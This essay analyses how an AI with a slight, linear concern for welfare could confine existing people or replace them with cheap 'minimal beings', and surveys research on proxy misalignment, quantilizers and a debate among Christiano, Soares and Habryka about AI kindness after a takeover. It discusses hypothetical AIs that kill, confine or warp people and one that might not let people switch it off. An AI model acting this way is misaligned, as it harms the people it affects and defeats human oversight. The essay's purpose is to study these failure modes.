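People get less out of a tenth room than a first. Such diminishing returns limit how much the AI gives each being, but not how much it spends on any one kind of being. If the welfare budget doubles, the AI can make twice as many beings and supply each of them as before, which doubles total welfare. Total welfare is therefore still linear in the budget, however sharply each individual's welfare levels off.

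A designer could go further and apply a curve to each individual's welfare before adding it up, so that improving a bad life counts for more than improving a good one. The next table shows what each kind of being then contributes per unit of resource.

| What each being adds | A | B | C | D | Who gets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | D |
| √v | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1 | D |
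| ln v | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0 | C |
| −1/v | −0.0001 | −0.0006 | −0.006 | −1 | Nobody |

The curve can change which kind of being gets the budget, but one kind still gets all of it. The logarithm moves the budget to simulated minds only because the example's units give a minimal being a welfare of exactly 1. The result is worse in the last row, where every being lowers the total, even one with a good life. The AI therefore does best with no beings at all and stops supporting the existing people.

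These curves do protect the worst off when the population is fixed, as it is for Ding and colleagues. But an AI that can create beings could respond to a badly represented person by adding a well-represented one.

### Reserving a floor for existing people

A floor sets aside part of the budget before the AI starts maximizing. If the AI must support 500 existing people living freely, they use half the budget and minimal beings get the rest. Each person kept lowers the total welfare the AI can reach by 990 units.

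*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies floors of this kind for AI models whose decisions affect many people. It shows that, with linear preferences, a floor has the same effect as extra weight on whoever would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the extra weight is 990, which raises a person's value from 10 to 1,000.

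At exactly that value, though, people and minimal beings tie, so the weight alone doesn't determine whether the AI supports none of the existing people, 500 of them, or all 1,000. Ding and colleagues have a similar theorem. If a set of minimum requirements is achievable, then under some choice of weights at least one of the best allocations meets them, but other equally good allocations may not. A designer who wants 500 people to survive should therefore specify that floor directly rather than the corresponding weight.

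Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried floors on data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Maximizing total welfare left some of them worse off than choosing responses at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from accommodating a few people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. In the AI's case, the loss also comes from the people the floor protects, but because of the resources they use.

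A floor protects only what it specifies. If it required only that 500 existing people stay alive, and not that they live freely, the AI would confine them. That would use 100,000 units instead of 500,000, leaving enough for 400,000 additional minimal beings. Wojtowicz and colleagues note more generally that if the features used to describe outcomes miss something people care about, the guarantee doesn't cover it. A floor on average welfare has a similar gap, because the AI could meet an average of 5 across the 1,000 people by keeping half of them at 10 and letting the others die.

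The designer also has to say what happens when the AI can't afford the floor. The theorem about extra weights assumes that some feasible allocation meets every floor, but none would with a budget of 400,000. The floor also has to constrain the whole utility function, because if it applied only to how the AI divides its welfare budget, the AI could still choose a small budget.

### Forbidding harm to existing people

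A rule against harm doesn't specify how many people to support or how, so it seems to need less detail. But an AI still needs a definition of harm, which the usual way of maximizing expected utility doesn't include.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, so an agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between them. Doctors prefer the first treatment, which never kills anyone who would have recovered without it.

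Richens and colleagues measure harm by how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action. If the person would have been no better off, the harm is zero. The agent multiplies the harm by a factor they call its *harm aversion* and subtracts the result from its utility.

Suppose that by default all 1,000 existing people go on living freely. Letting one die is then a harm of 10, and confining one is a harm of 2. The AI's choice depends on its harm aversion.

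| Harm aversion | Existing people | Minimal beings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 | None survive | 1,000,000 |
| 24 to 399 | 1,000 in confinement | 800,000 |
| Above 399 | 1,000 living freely | 0 |

The middle row covers most of the range because confinement frees 800 units of resource per person and lowers that person's welfare by only 2. A penalty proportional to harm is least effective against small harms that free a lot of resources. An absolute ban on harm would keep everyone free, but almost anything an AI does on a large scale harms somebody slightly. The designer would therefore have to allow harm below some threshold, and the AI could then harm everyone up to that threshold.

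What counts as harm also depends on the default action. If the default is to leave people's sunlight alone, taking it is a harm. But if the AI has already enclosed the Sun and the default is to send no light to Earth, people would die under the default too, so letting them die doesn't count as harming them.

The AI must also calculate harm separately for each person. Richens and colleagues model a single user. If the AI treated humanity as that user and total welfare as that user's utility, replacing everyone with minimal beings would raise the total and count as a benefit with no harm.

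Whether the rule should cover neglect is less obvious. Richens and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov's law against allowing humanity to come to harm through inaction could prohibit either causing harm by doing nothing or merely failing to help. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) presents a formal model of AI care in which failing to meet an active need counts as a lapse, so the rule creates a duty to help. People who depend on an AI for food and energy would need the rule to include that duty.

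Definitions of harm also give different results when there is more than one culprit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that a decision harms someone on the counterfactual account if they would have been better off without it, and on the causal account if it is a cause of harm. Suppose one AI takes Earth's sunlight an hour before a rival would have taken it. On a simple counterfactual test, it has deprived people of an hour, but on the causal account it has killed them. Richens and colleagues think a more careful causal analysis can resolve such cases, but a designer would have to build it in.

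### Counting only named individuals

If the welfare term counts only the 1,000 people on a list, the AI gains nothing by creating other beings. With a budget of 1,000,000 units, it can support all 1,000 people living freely, for a total welfare of 10,000. Confining them would free resources, but spending those resources on anything else would not increase the welfare term.

With a smaller budget, the AI would confine some people before it let anyone die. With 600,000 units, it could support 600 people living freely, which would produce 6,000 units of welfare. It would instead support 500 living freely and 500 in confinement, because that would produce 9,000.

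This is also the case in which diminishing returns within each individual's life help. If a person's welfare rose in proportion to the resources they received, the AI would give everything to whoever on the list gained the most welfare per unit. Because welfare levels off, the AI spreads the resources among people on the list.

The difficult part is defining who is on the list. If a digital copy of a listed person counted as one more instance of that person, the AI could make 50,000 copies and spend the whole budget on simulated minds. If the term counted each person only once but accepted a digital version, the AI would have no reason to make extra copies, but it might still upload people when resources were short. The definition also needs a limit on how much the AI may change someone. An AI could rewire a listed person to need almost nothing and enjoy everything, and philosophers disagree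 about whether the result would still be that person.

The list would also exclude children born later. An AI with this term would have a strong reason to keep the listed people alive as long as possible, and no reason of its own to care about anyone else. Whether training would ever produce concern for particular individuals is a separate question.

### When costs rise with numbers

All of these remedies change what the AI values. The corner solution also requires total cost to be proportional to the number of beings, which might not be true even if the welfare term is linear.

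Suppose the first minimal being uses 1 unit of resource, and the amount needed for the next one rises by 1 unit for every 100,000 made, because the best sites and materials run out. The AI makes minimal beings until the next one would use 2.5 units, because at that point a simulated mind gives as much welfare per unit of resource. It ends up with a mixture of 150,000 minimal beings and 36,875 simulated minds, but no existing people.

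Existing people get nothing unless the resources needed to make each other kind of being rise until making one more is no better a use of resources than supporting an existing person. For minimal beings, they have to rise a hundredfold. In the last row of the opening table, the resources needed for the next being of a given kind grow by their original amount for every ten of that kind the AI makes. The AI then stops at 990 minimal beings, 390 simulated minds and 30 people in confinement, and uses the rest of its resources to support 775 existing people living freely. It is hard to see why the resources needed to copy software would rise that fast.

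The increase also has to differ between kinds of being. If energy became harder to collect, every being would use more resources in the same proportion, and their order would stay the same. Separate limits on resources can also produce a mixture. If the AI had fixed supplies of energy and matter and couldn't convert one into the other, its best choice might include two kinds of being. With a linear term, it would never need more kinds than there are limits.

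If each being of a kind costs less to make as their number grows, the AI has even more reason to spend its whole budget on one kind. The first minimal being might take a great deal of research, and later ones almost none. If the research used 500,000 units of the budget, the AI would still make minimal beings, because the 500,000 it could then make would produce more welfare than 50,000 simulated minds. If the research used 700,000 units, the AI would make the simulated minds instead, and existing people would still get nothing.

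## Measuring how much is lost when the weights are wrong

A designer who accepts a linear welfare term might still hope to get its weights nearly right. Researchers have studied mathematically how much harm a mistake would do. In their models, an AI maximizes a *proxy*, a goal that imperfectly matches human values, and the researchers calculate how good the result is by those values.

### Leaving something out

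*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. Human utility rises with every attribute, but resources limit which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The AI's proxy for human utility rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

Their first theorem is that if the AI brings the world to a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor. The reasoning resembles the proof that one kind of being gets the whole welfare budget. If an ignored attribute were above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy's value, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

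Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and human utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement. If the minimum for each is zero, the system ends up with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, which gives a human utility of only about 14.1.

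The table follows such a system from a starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better. Most of the harm comes late, and the last 1% of the proxy's value accounts for nearly a third of the drop from 20.

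Human utility in this example is linear with equal weights, yet the best outcome is an even mixture because the limit is curved. Each additional unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last, as in the previous section. If the limit were that the four attributes add up to at most 20, every mixture totaling 20 would be equally good. If one weight were then even slightly larger than the others, the best outcome would put everything into that attribute.

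A second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the outcomes that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without exhausting the resources or bringing utility below that level. Under this condition, an AI with an incomplete proxy will push human utility below any given level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough.

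### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because floors may not be low. In one example, the two attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Human utility is x + y, so the best outcome is about 3.32 of each. An AI that maximizes happiness alone gets about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Human utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

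The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. A proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The condition also fails in a simple linear case. If human utility is x + 2y and x + y can't exceed 5, an AI that maximizes y alone does what people would want, even though it ignores x.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some ignored attribute is above its floor today and every possible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When the condition holds, an AI that fully maximizes the proxy makes the world worse than it is today. For a welfare term that ignored freedom, the condition would mean that no increase in numbers or comfort could make up for losing all freedom. Many people would accept that, but someone who simply adds up welfare might not.

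Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is how far the outcome falls short of the best possible one, and *actual proxy loss* is how far it falls short of the present. In the example with happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is 2.4 wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 from the better starting point and −0.25 from the worse one. The actual loss matters for deciding whether to use the AI at all, and the ideal loss matters for deciding whether to spend more on improving its goal.

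Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that leave something out. Neth points out that a proxy can also include everything but weigh it wrongly, for example if a designer doesn't know the right weights and uses x + y. The AI in the argument about linear welfare terms might well have a proxy of this second kind. It could value each existing person more than a minimal being, but not by enough.

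### Counting everything at the wrong rate

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such goals. It calls a goal a *tradeoff proxy* if it rises with every attribute people care about but may swap one attribute for another at a different rate than people would. An AI with such a goal ends up on the *efficient frontier*, the set of outcomes from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another.

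Their theorem shows how bad the result can be when the possible levels of the attributes are bounded. For any level η below the best attainable human value, some tradeoff proxy, optimized strongly enough, brings human value down to η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value that low. So an AI's goal can include all the right attributes and still lead it to choose the point on the frontier that people value least. The proof constructs a goal that rises with every attribute and is highest at that point.

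In one example, an AI manages a restaurant's budget and kitchen, and cares about both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. Better ingredients increase satisfaction but mean fewer meals. A goal that rises with both can still be highest when the AI gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

Cross and colleagues also mention a linear case, in which people value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b. Suppose a and b can't be negative and their sum can't exceed 1. People would put everything into a, which they value at 2, but the AI puts everything into b, which people value at 1. People lose half the value they could have had, the largest loss possible when a and b add up to 1.

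The loss depends on both the shape of the limit and the error in the weights. In the table, people always value 2a + b, and the loss is a percentage of the best they could get.

| AI's weights on a and b | Loss if a + b ≤ 1 | Loss if a² + b² ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.9 and 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 55% |

With the curved limit, a small error does little harm and a larger one does more. An error under the straight limit matters only if it changes which attribute ranks first. The AI can understate the relative value of a by a factor of 1.8 without any loss, but understating it by slightly more than a factor of 2 loses half the value. Once the AI has chosen the wrong corner, the loss depends only on human values. If people valued a at 100 times b, the loss would be 99%.

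The worst outcome here is to have neither attribute, and no AI that counts both would choose it. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if that outcome is on the efficient frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

They also examine goals that match human values about almost every outcome. In one example, two trains approach a junction, and an AI controls two switches. It rates three of the four settings as people do, but gives the highest rating to the one that makes the trains crash. They prove that in a continuous world, however small and rare the permitted disagreements with human values are, some goal within those limits is still disastrous. Such a goal can have a narrow spike of value at the worst outcome. A welfare term could have a similar flaw if it agreed with people about every being that had ever lived but was wrong only about a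 minimal being that nobody had yet built.

### Outcomes that no weights select

The goal in the restaurant example may be curved. Some frontiers have points that no constant weights can reach. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper about software for balancing several objectives, calls a frontier point *supported* if it is the best choice under some weighted sum, and *unsupported* otherwise.

If the set of attainable outcomes is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, every frontier point is best for some weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem, although some of the weights may have to be zero. On the quarter circle a² + b² = 1, for example, the end with no b is best only if b has zero weight. A restaurant AI with constant weights and a frontier of this shape would therefore keep some satisfaction if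 it gave satisfaction any positive weight. To give up satisfaction completely, it would need a curved goal, such as meals + satisfaction³/3.

On a straight frontier, a mixture can be a best choice only when the weights make different outcomes tie. Such ties are rare on a frontier of any shape. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that for almost every set of weights, all the best choices have the same levels of every attribute.

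A frontier can also bow inward if specializing gets more out of the resources than mixing does. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weightings on such a frontier and reached only its ends. A rule that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall did reach the middle. Suppose √a + √b can't exceed 1 and people need equal amounts of a and b. They would choose 0.25 of each, but any weighted sum is highest at a full unit of one or the other. Better weights can't help there, because people's values aren't linear.

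### Number against humanness

A welfare term might count both how many beings there are and how human they are. Suppose a being's humanness h runs from 0 to 1 and its value is hᵍ, so that a higher g gives partly human beings less value. The term is still linear, because it adds these values. The next table uses the budget of 1,000,000 units and the four kinds of being from the earlier example, but replaces their values with invented humanness scores.

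| Kind the budget goes to | Number | h | Total if g = 0.5 | If g = 2 | If g = 6 | If g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: existing people living freely | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| B: people in confinement | 5,000 | 0.8 | 4,472 | 3,200 | **1,311** | 839 |
| C: simulated minds | 50,000 | 0.5 | 35,355 | **12,500** | 781 | 195 |
| D: minimal beings | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | **100,000** | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

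An AI with any of these values of g prefers more beings to fewer, and prefers beings that are more human-like. All four kinds of being are on the efficient frontier, because a kind that allows more beings is always less human-like. Each kind is the best choice for one of the four AIs.

If the right value of g is 8, the last column gives the human measure of value. An AI with a g of 6 deprives people of 16% of the value they could have had, one with a g of 2 deprives them of 80%, and one with a g of 0.5 deprives them of almost all of it. An AI with a g of 7.5 deprives them of nothing, even though its g is also wrong.

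With these numbers, people living freely get the budget only if g is above 7.2. At that level, a 10% drop in humanness removes more than half of a being's value. g has to be this high because confinement lowers humanness by only a fifth but resource use by four-fifths. More generally, an AI with such a term makes beings less human for as long as doing so reduces their resource use by a larger percentage than their value.

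### How likely a large loss is

The theorem about tradeoff proxies shows that harmful goals exist, but doesn't give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that the most natural goals to pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. Calculating the probability would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. A natural guess is that training favors simple goals, but a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

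We can make a rough estimate for 2a + b with the straight limit. Suppose the AI's relative weight on a is right on average but typically off by a factor of two in either direction (normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two). Then the chance that the AI puts b first is about 16%, and the expected loss is 8%.

The AI is more likely to choose wrongly when it compares thousands of possible beings instead of two attributes, because the design it ranks first is likely to be one whose value it has overestimated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of maximizing an imperfect measure depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are common enough, further optimization leads to worse results on the true goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains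 useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if a highly capable AI maximizes a fixed goal and does acceptably well on average, the goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about human values. The term p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D is how far the acceptable level of performance exceeds what an AI would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary goal.

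If the acceptable level is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the goal needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them.

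Their bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other or, in a second version, of any outcome outside its own group. A linear welfare term is at the opposite extreme, because a few weights determine the value of every combination of beings. Putting four known kinds of being in the right order takes only about 5 bits. A designer would need far more information to anticipate every other kind that an AI could invent.

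### Optimizing less

All these results assume that the AI optimizes very hard. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some goal that contains very little information about human values would improve on the starting point if the AI pursued it weakly enough.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is a proposal for limiting optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original range. So if one in 100,000 of the original actions would replace people with minimal beings, the quantilizer takes such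 an action with a probability of at most one in 1,000. A maximizer would take such an action if it scored highest.

This protection is only as good as the original range of actions. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defends relying on human demonstrations by arguing that teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The risk also grows with the number of such decisions the AI makes.

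Stopping a little short of the maximum helps much less on a straight frontier than on a curved one. If the recommender system had stopped at 99% of its best score, it could have kept human utility at 16 instead of 14.1. In the original example with minimal beings, an AI that stopped at 99% of the greatest total welfare could keep at most 10 of the 1,000 existing people, and it would have no particular reason to use the remaining 1% for them.

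Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means letting the AI pursue the best available proxy until people notice that things are getting worse, then switching it off and looking for a better proxy. This requires that people can tell when things are getting worse, that the AI lets them switch it off, and that it works slowly enough for them to react. The recommender system goes through a long stretch of gradual decline, which gives its designers some warning. An AI replacing people with minimal beings gains the same 990 units of welfare from every person it stops supporting, so its welfare term gives it no reason to slow down or stop partway.

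## Judging whether an AI's care would attach to existing people

The calculations so far model an AI's slight care as a preference for beings of a certain kind, so existing people compete for resources with anything else that fits the description. Paul Christiano thinks this is the wrong picture of kindness. Someone who is kind to a cow wants that cow to get what it wants, whereas a better-designed object could more fully satisfy a preference for cow-shaped objects. An AI that was slightly kind to people in Christiano's sense would have no reason to replace them with minimal beings, however few resources those beings used.

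Christiano made this argument in 2023, in a long online exchange with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. They disagree about what an AI with a slight concern for people would care about, and about how likely an AI is to have the right kind of concern.

### Preferences that aren't about people

In his remark about cow-shaped objects, Christiano concedes that people wouldn't be safe with an AI that merely liked something they happened to supply. Others have been more hopeful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI that wanted to make things as simple as possible would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. Elon Musk's company xAI plans to make its AI value truth and curiosity, and expects this to keep people safe because people generate truths and are interesting.

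In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of the symmetry-loving AI described earlier. People may be a good source of what the AI wants, but they are very unlikely to be the best one. Even an AI that wanted only the kinds of truth humans tend to express could get more of them by some means other than letting people live as they like.

Farming shows what happens to creatures whose keepers want only their products. Farmers have bred some chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Even farmers who know their cattle well decide which animals mate. Several startups are trying to make beef without cows. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care how hens live as well as what eggs cost. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would likewise have to care about people directly.

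The hens are a problem for Christiano's argument too. Humans care a little about animals, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that they put far more resources into eating them than into protecting them. Christiano claims only that humans won't kill weaker creatures for arbitrarily small gains. An AI could be kind in his sense and still kill people if their deaths helped it enough with something else.

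### A sum over beings or a function of people's wishes

A linear welfare term has the form

W = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

with one entry for every qualifying being in the outcome. The AI chooses how many entries there are and who fills them. Christiano's kindness looks more like

K = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

where n is the number of existing people, and each s measures how far the outcome gives one of them what they want.

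W and K are both sums with constant weights, but W counts whoever exists, while K has terms only for particular people who already exist. In the earlier example, replacing one existing person with minimal beings raised W by 990. It would lower K, because nearly everyone objects to being replaced. New beings add to K only if existing people want them to exist, as they might want grandchildren.

K also differs from one of the previous remedies, a term that counts the welfare of named individuals. An AI with that term could confine people whenever it judged that this did them little harm. Under K, the AI would value confinement only as much as the people concerned do.

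An AI could have both terms. Suppose its utility is W + βK, and s is 1 for a person who gets what they want and 0 for one who doesn't. In the same example, the AI keeps a person only if β is above 990. So some concern for people's wishes isn't enough if the AI also values any being that qualifies.

Soares doubts that humans have a concern like K. He says he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. The first option then gets nothing, which is a corner solution between two ways of helping the same fish. More generally, an option that seems certain to get a trillionth of someone's resources can get none if a similar option is even better.

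He expects that humans who met a young alien species would do the same, teaching the aliens about friendship before granting them any wishes. He calls what Christiano describes "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other associations. If humans don't have pseudokindness, they are no evidence that AIs would have it.

Christiano replies that ordinary helpers consult the creatures they are helping, and try something else if the creatures really dislike the help. He grants that some utilitarians might, without reflection, help people in a way that most people would consider as bad as murder. But he thinks this is unusual, and that most helpers would notice that the beneficiaries don't want to be murdered, and so wouldn't murder them.

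This is a good answer to the prediction that a kind AI would replace people, because the people would object and the AI would need no subtle philosophy to understand their objection. It is a weaker answer to the fish example, because nobody can ask the fish, and the improved fish might be glad of the change.

### Many ways to grant a wish

K doesn't specify which of a person's wishes count. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways an AI might care slightly about free people getting what they want.

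| What the AI tries to satisfy | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Any wish that anyone makes | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Each person's wishes, with people kept apart | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Everyone's apparent preferences | The AI serves spite and vengeance along with love |
| The values of the 2020s | People outgrow them, but the AI enforces them for tens of thousands of years |
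| Wishes that people develop under the AI's influence | The AI steers people toward wishes that it prefers |

They offer these as illustrations, and think an AI most likely wouldn't care at all. The five cases are reasons to fear a slightly kind AI. But none of them involves replacing people with something that uses fewer resources, so they don't support the prediction that other beings would get the welfare budget.

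An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Many humans want to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably change it, for instance by getting rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or by giving anaesthetics to animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it in ways the AI considered improvements.

Soares raises two further problems with following people's wishes. Babies can't say whether they want to grow up, so an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let it age. And adults' preferences aren't very consistent. People might endorse every step in a series of changes and reach a result they would have rejected at the start. Suppose someone agrees to feel less grief, then less boredom, then less need for company, and is happy with each change. A helper who asked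 only about the next step would not learn that the original person might have thought the final result no better than death.

Soares thinks avoiding such results requires something like *extrapolated volition*, or what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He finds it much easier to believe that an AI would care about satisfying preferences in some sense than in this sense.

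Yudkowsky and Soares think that pointing an AI at people's wishes is easier than listing everything people value. In principle, an AI could aim to do what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, so its developers wouldn't need to settle every weight in advance. But the AI would still need the right notion of who the humans are and what they are trying to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe present training methods can supply it.

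Christiano doesn't think a helper has to follow people's extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone. People who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect that person's autonomy too. He imagines members of a weaker species discussing whether the arriving humans will murder them all. One hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, since the humans gain nothing from killing them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice. Another is certain the humans will impose a transformation as bad as murder. Christiano finds the first view more realistic.

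Another participant asked why an AI that feared getting someone's preferences wrong wouldn't leave that person alone. A third suggested treating noninterference as a first approximation to kindness. The AI would give people and their surroundings a fixed allotment and let them carry on. This avoids Soares's series of tempting offers because the AI makes none. But the AI couldn't ignore people entirely, since if it had enclosed the Sun, it would still have to let through the sunlight they need.

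After the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI with more or less random drives would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He granted that such drives might commonly produce concern for agents that already exist. He thought this argument plausibly supported a probability of at least one in a thousand, though he hadn't settled on a final number.

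An AI can have the same economic motive to warp people as to replace them. If K measures how well an outcome satisfies the wishes people have at the end, the AI can raise K by giving them wishes that need few resources to satisfy. Measuring the wishes they had at the start removes this incentive, but the AI may then hold people to wishes they would have outgrown.

### How reflection could change what an AI cares about

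Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that a concern like K would last. An AI might have it at a roughly human level of ability but lose it after thinking much longer and understanding the world better. He suspects that the simple-sounding idea "respect the preferences of weak agents that exist" relies on confused notions ("agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences") that a much more intelligent mind would replace.

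He compares this to the way people stopped caring about gods. Someone from an earlier age might find it harsh that later generations would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. The later generations don't think they are being harsh, because they no longer believe "god" refers to anything real.

Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he would end up giving the beings alive in 2022 no special consideration over others who could exist. He also expects that an AI that cared about something human-like would compare people with an ideal that they fall short of. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind that produces internet text better than humans do. An AI could therefore start with K and end with something close to W.

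Christiano answers that this prediction applies to humans as much as to AIs, and implies that people who reflected for long enough would destroy the creatures around them and make better ones. He doesn't believe that humanity would lose 99% of its kindness to existing creatures through reflection. He calls the willingness to replace them utilitarian, or at least impartial between creatures that exist and creatures that could. Habryka rejects that label because he expects the concepts to change, whatever anyone thinks about impartiality.

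Ryan Greenblatt, who also joined the exchange, thought that on reflection he might want to end any existing copies of himself to free resources for something better. His present self would accept that decision, but he wouldn't do the same to people who preferred to stay alive. This is again the difference between K and W, and it shows that someone can be impartial about their own survival without treating other people as replaceable.

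The comparison with gods also has a weakness. People stopped caring about gods because they concluded that gods didn't exist. To stop caring about people for the same reason, an AI would have to decide that the concepts "person" and "want" are as badly mistaken as "god", even while people are telling it that they want to live.

According to another reply, agents don't reflect in ways they foresee will end in something horrifying, so an AI that began with some kindness would steer its own development to keep that kindness. This works only if the AI can foresee the outcome. If each change to its concepts looks like an improvement, it could lose its kindness much as Soares's people could lose themselves.

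### What training on human text suggests

Christiano treats humans as the one intelligent species whose kindness we have been able to observe. He accepts that arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower the chance of kindness in AIs to about 50% or somewhat less, but he thinks a figure near zero is absurd.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten such peculiarities, including the need to trade favors, the use of empathy to understand others, and religion. Christiano thinks a long list supports his view. Humans could easily be an extreme case if a single accident had made them kind. But the effects of many small, separate causes would tend to average out, and other kinds of mind would probably have some causes of their own. With ten independent causes of equal size, the spread relative to the average would be about a third as large as with one. This argument assumes that a comparable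 set of causes would act on AIs, which Yudkowsky disputes.

Christiano sees several ways AI training could produce kindness. Being kind to humans is a good strategy during training, the models learn to imitate humans who are known to be kind, and people expect them to appear kind. He finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were very clever, whereas AI training continues as the AI becomes more capable and could eventually remove its kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training.

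Carlsmith, who made the earlier estimates of the brain's computation, notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early in its training, so later training is more likely to build its motives out of those concepts. He acknowledges that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

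The text also includes many stories and letters that describe attachments to particular people, and under ordinary morality a murderer can't make up for the crime by having a baby. Later training rewards a model for finding out what its user wants and doing it. All of this favors K over W.

Other features of training favor W. The user is usually a stranger, and a different one in each conversation. A model rewarded when people approve of its answers might learn to value approval from anyone who counts as a person, and would then have no reason to prefer the approval of people now alive. One reader of Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover thinks that if anything from human-related training goals survived in an AI that took over, it would nearly always lead the AI to simulate minimal beings, in this case low-fidelity humans who praised its work around the clock.

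The same reader argues that an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment work went very well, in which case there would be no takeover. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI's care was missing or misdirected. Christiano and Greenblatt would answer that a very small amount of care could arise without much deliberate effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt even this. They suspect that picking up odd concerns from whatever ideas one comes across is a human quirk related to peer pressure and tribal life. They also warn against concluding that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. No AI in 2026 can make a substitute for the person it is talking to, so both W and K would lead it to help that person. Its good behaviour therefore can't show which term it has.

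### Rejecting actions instead of ranking outcomes

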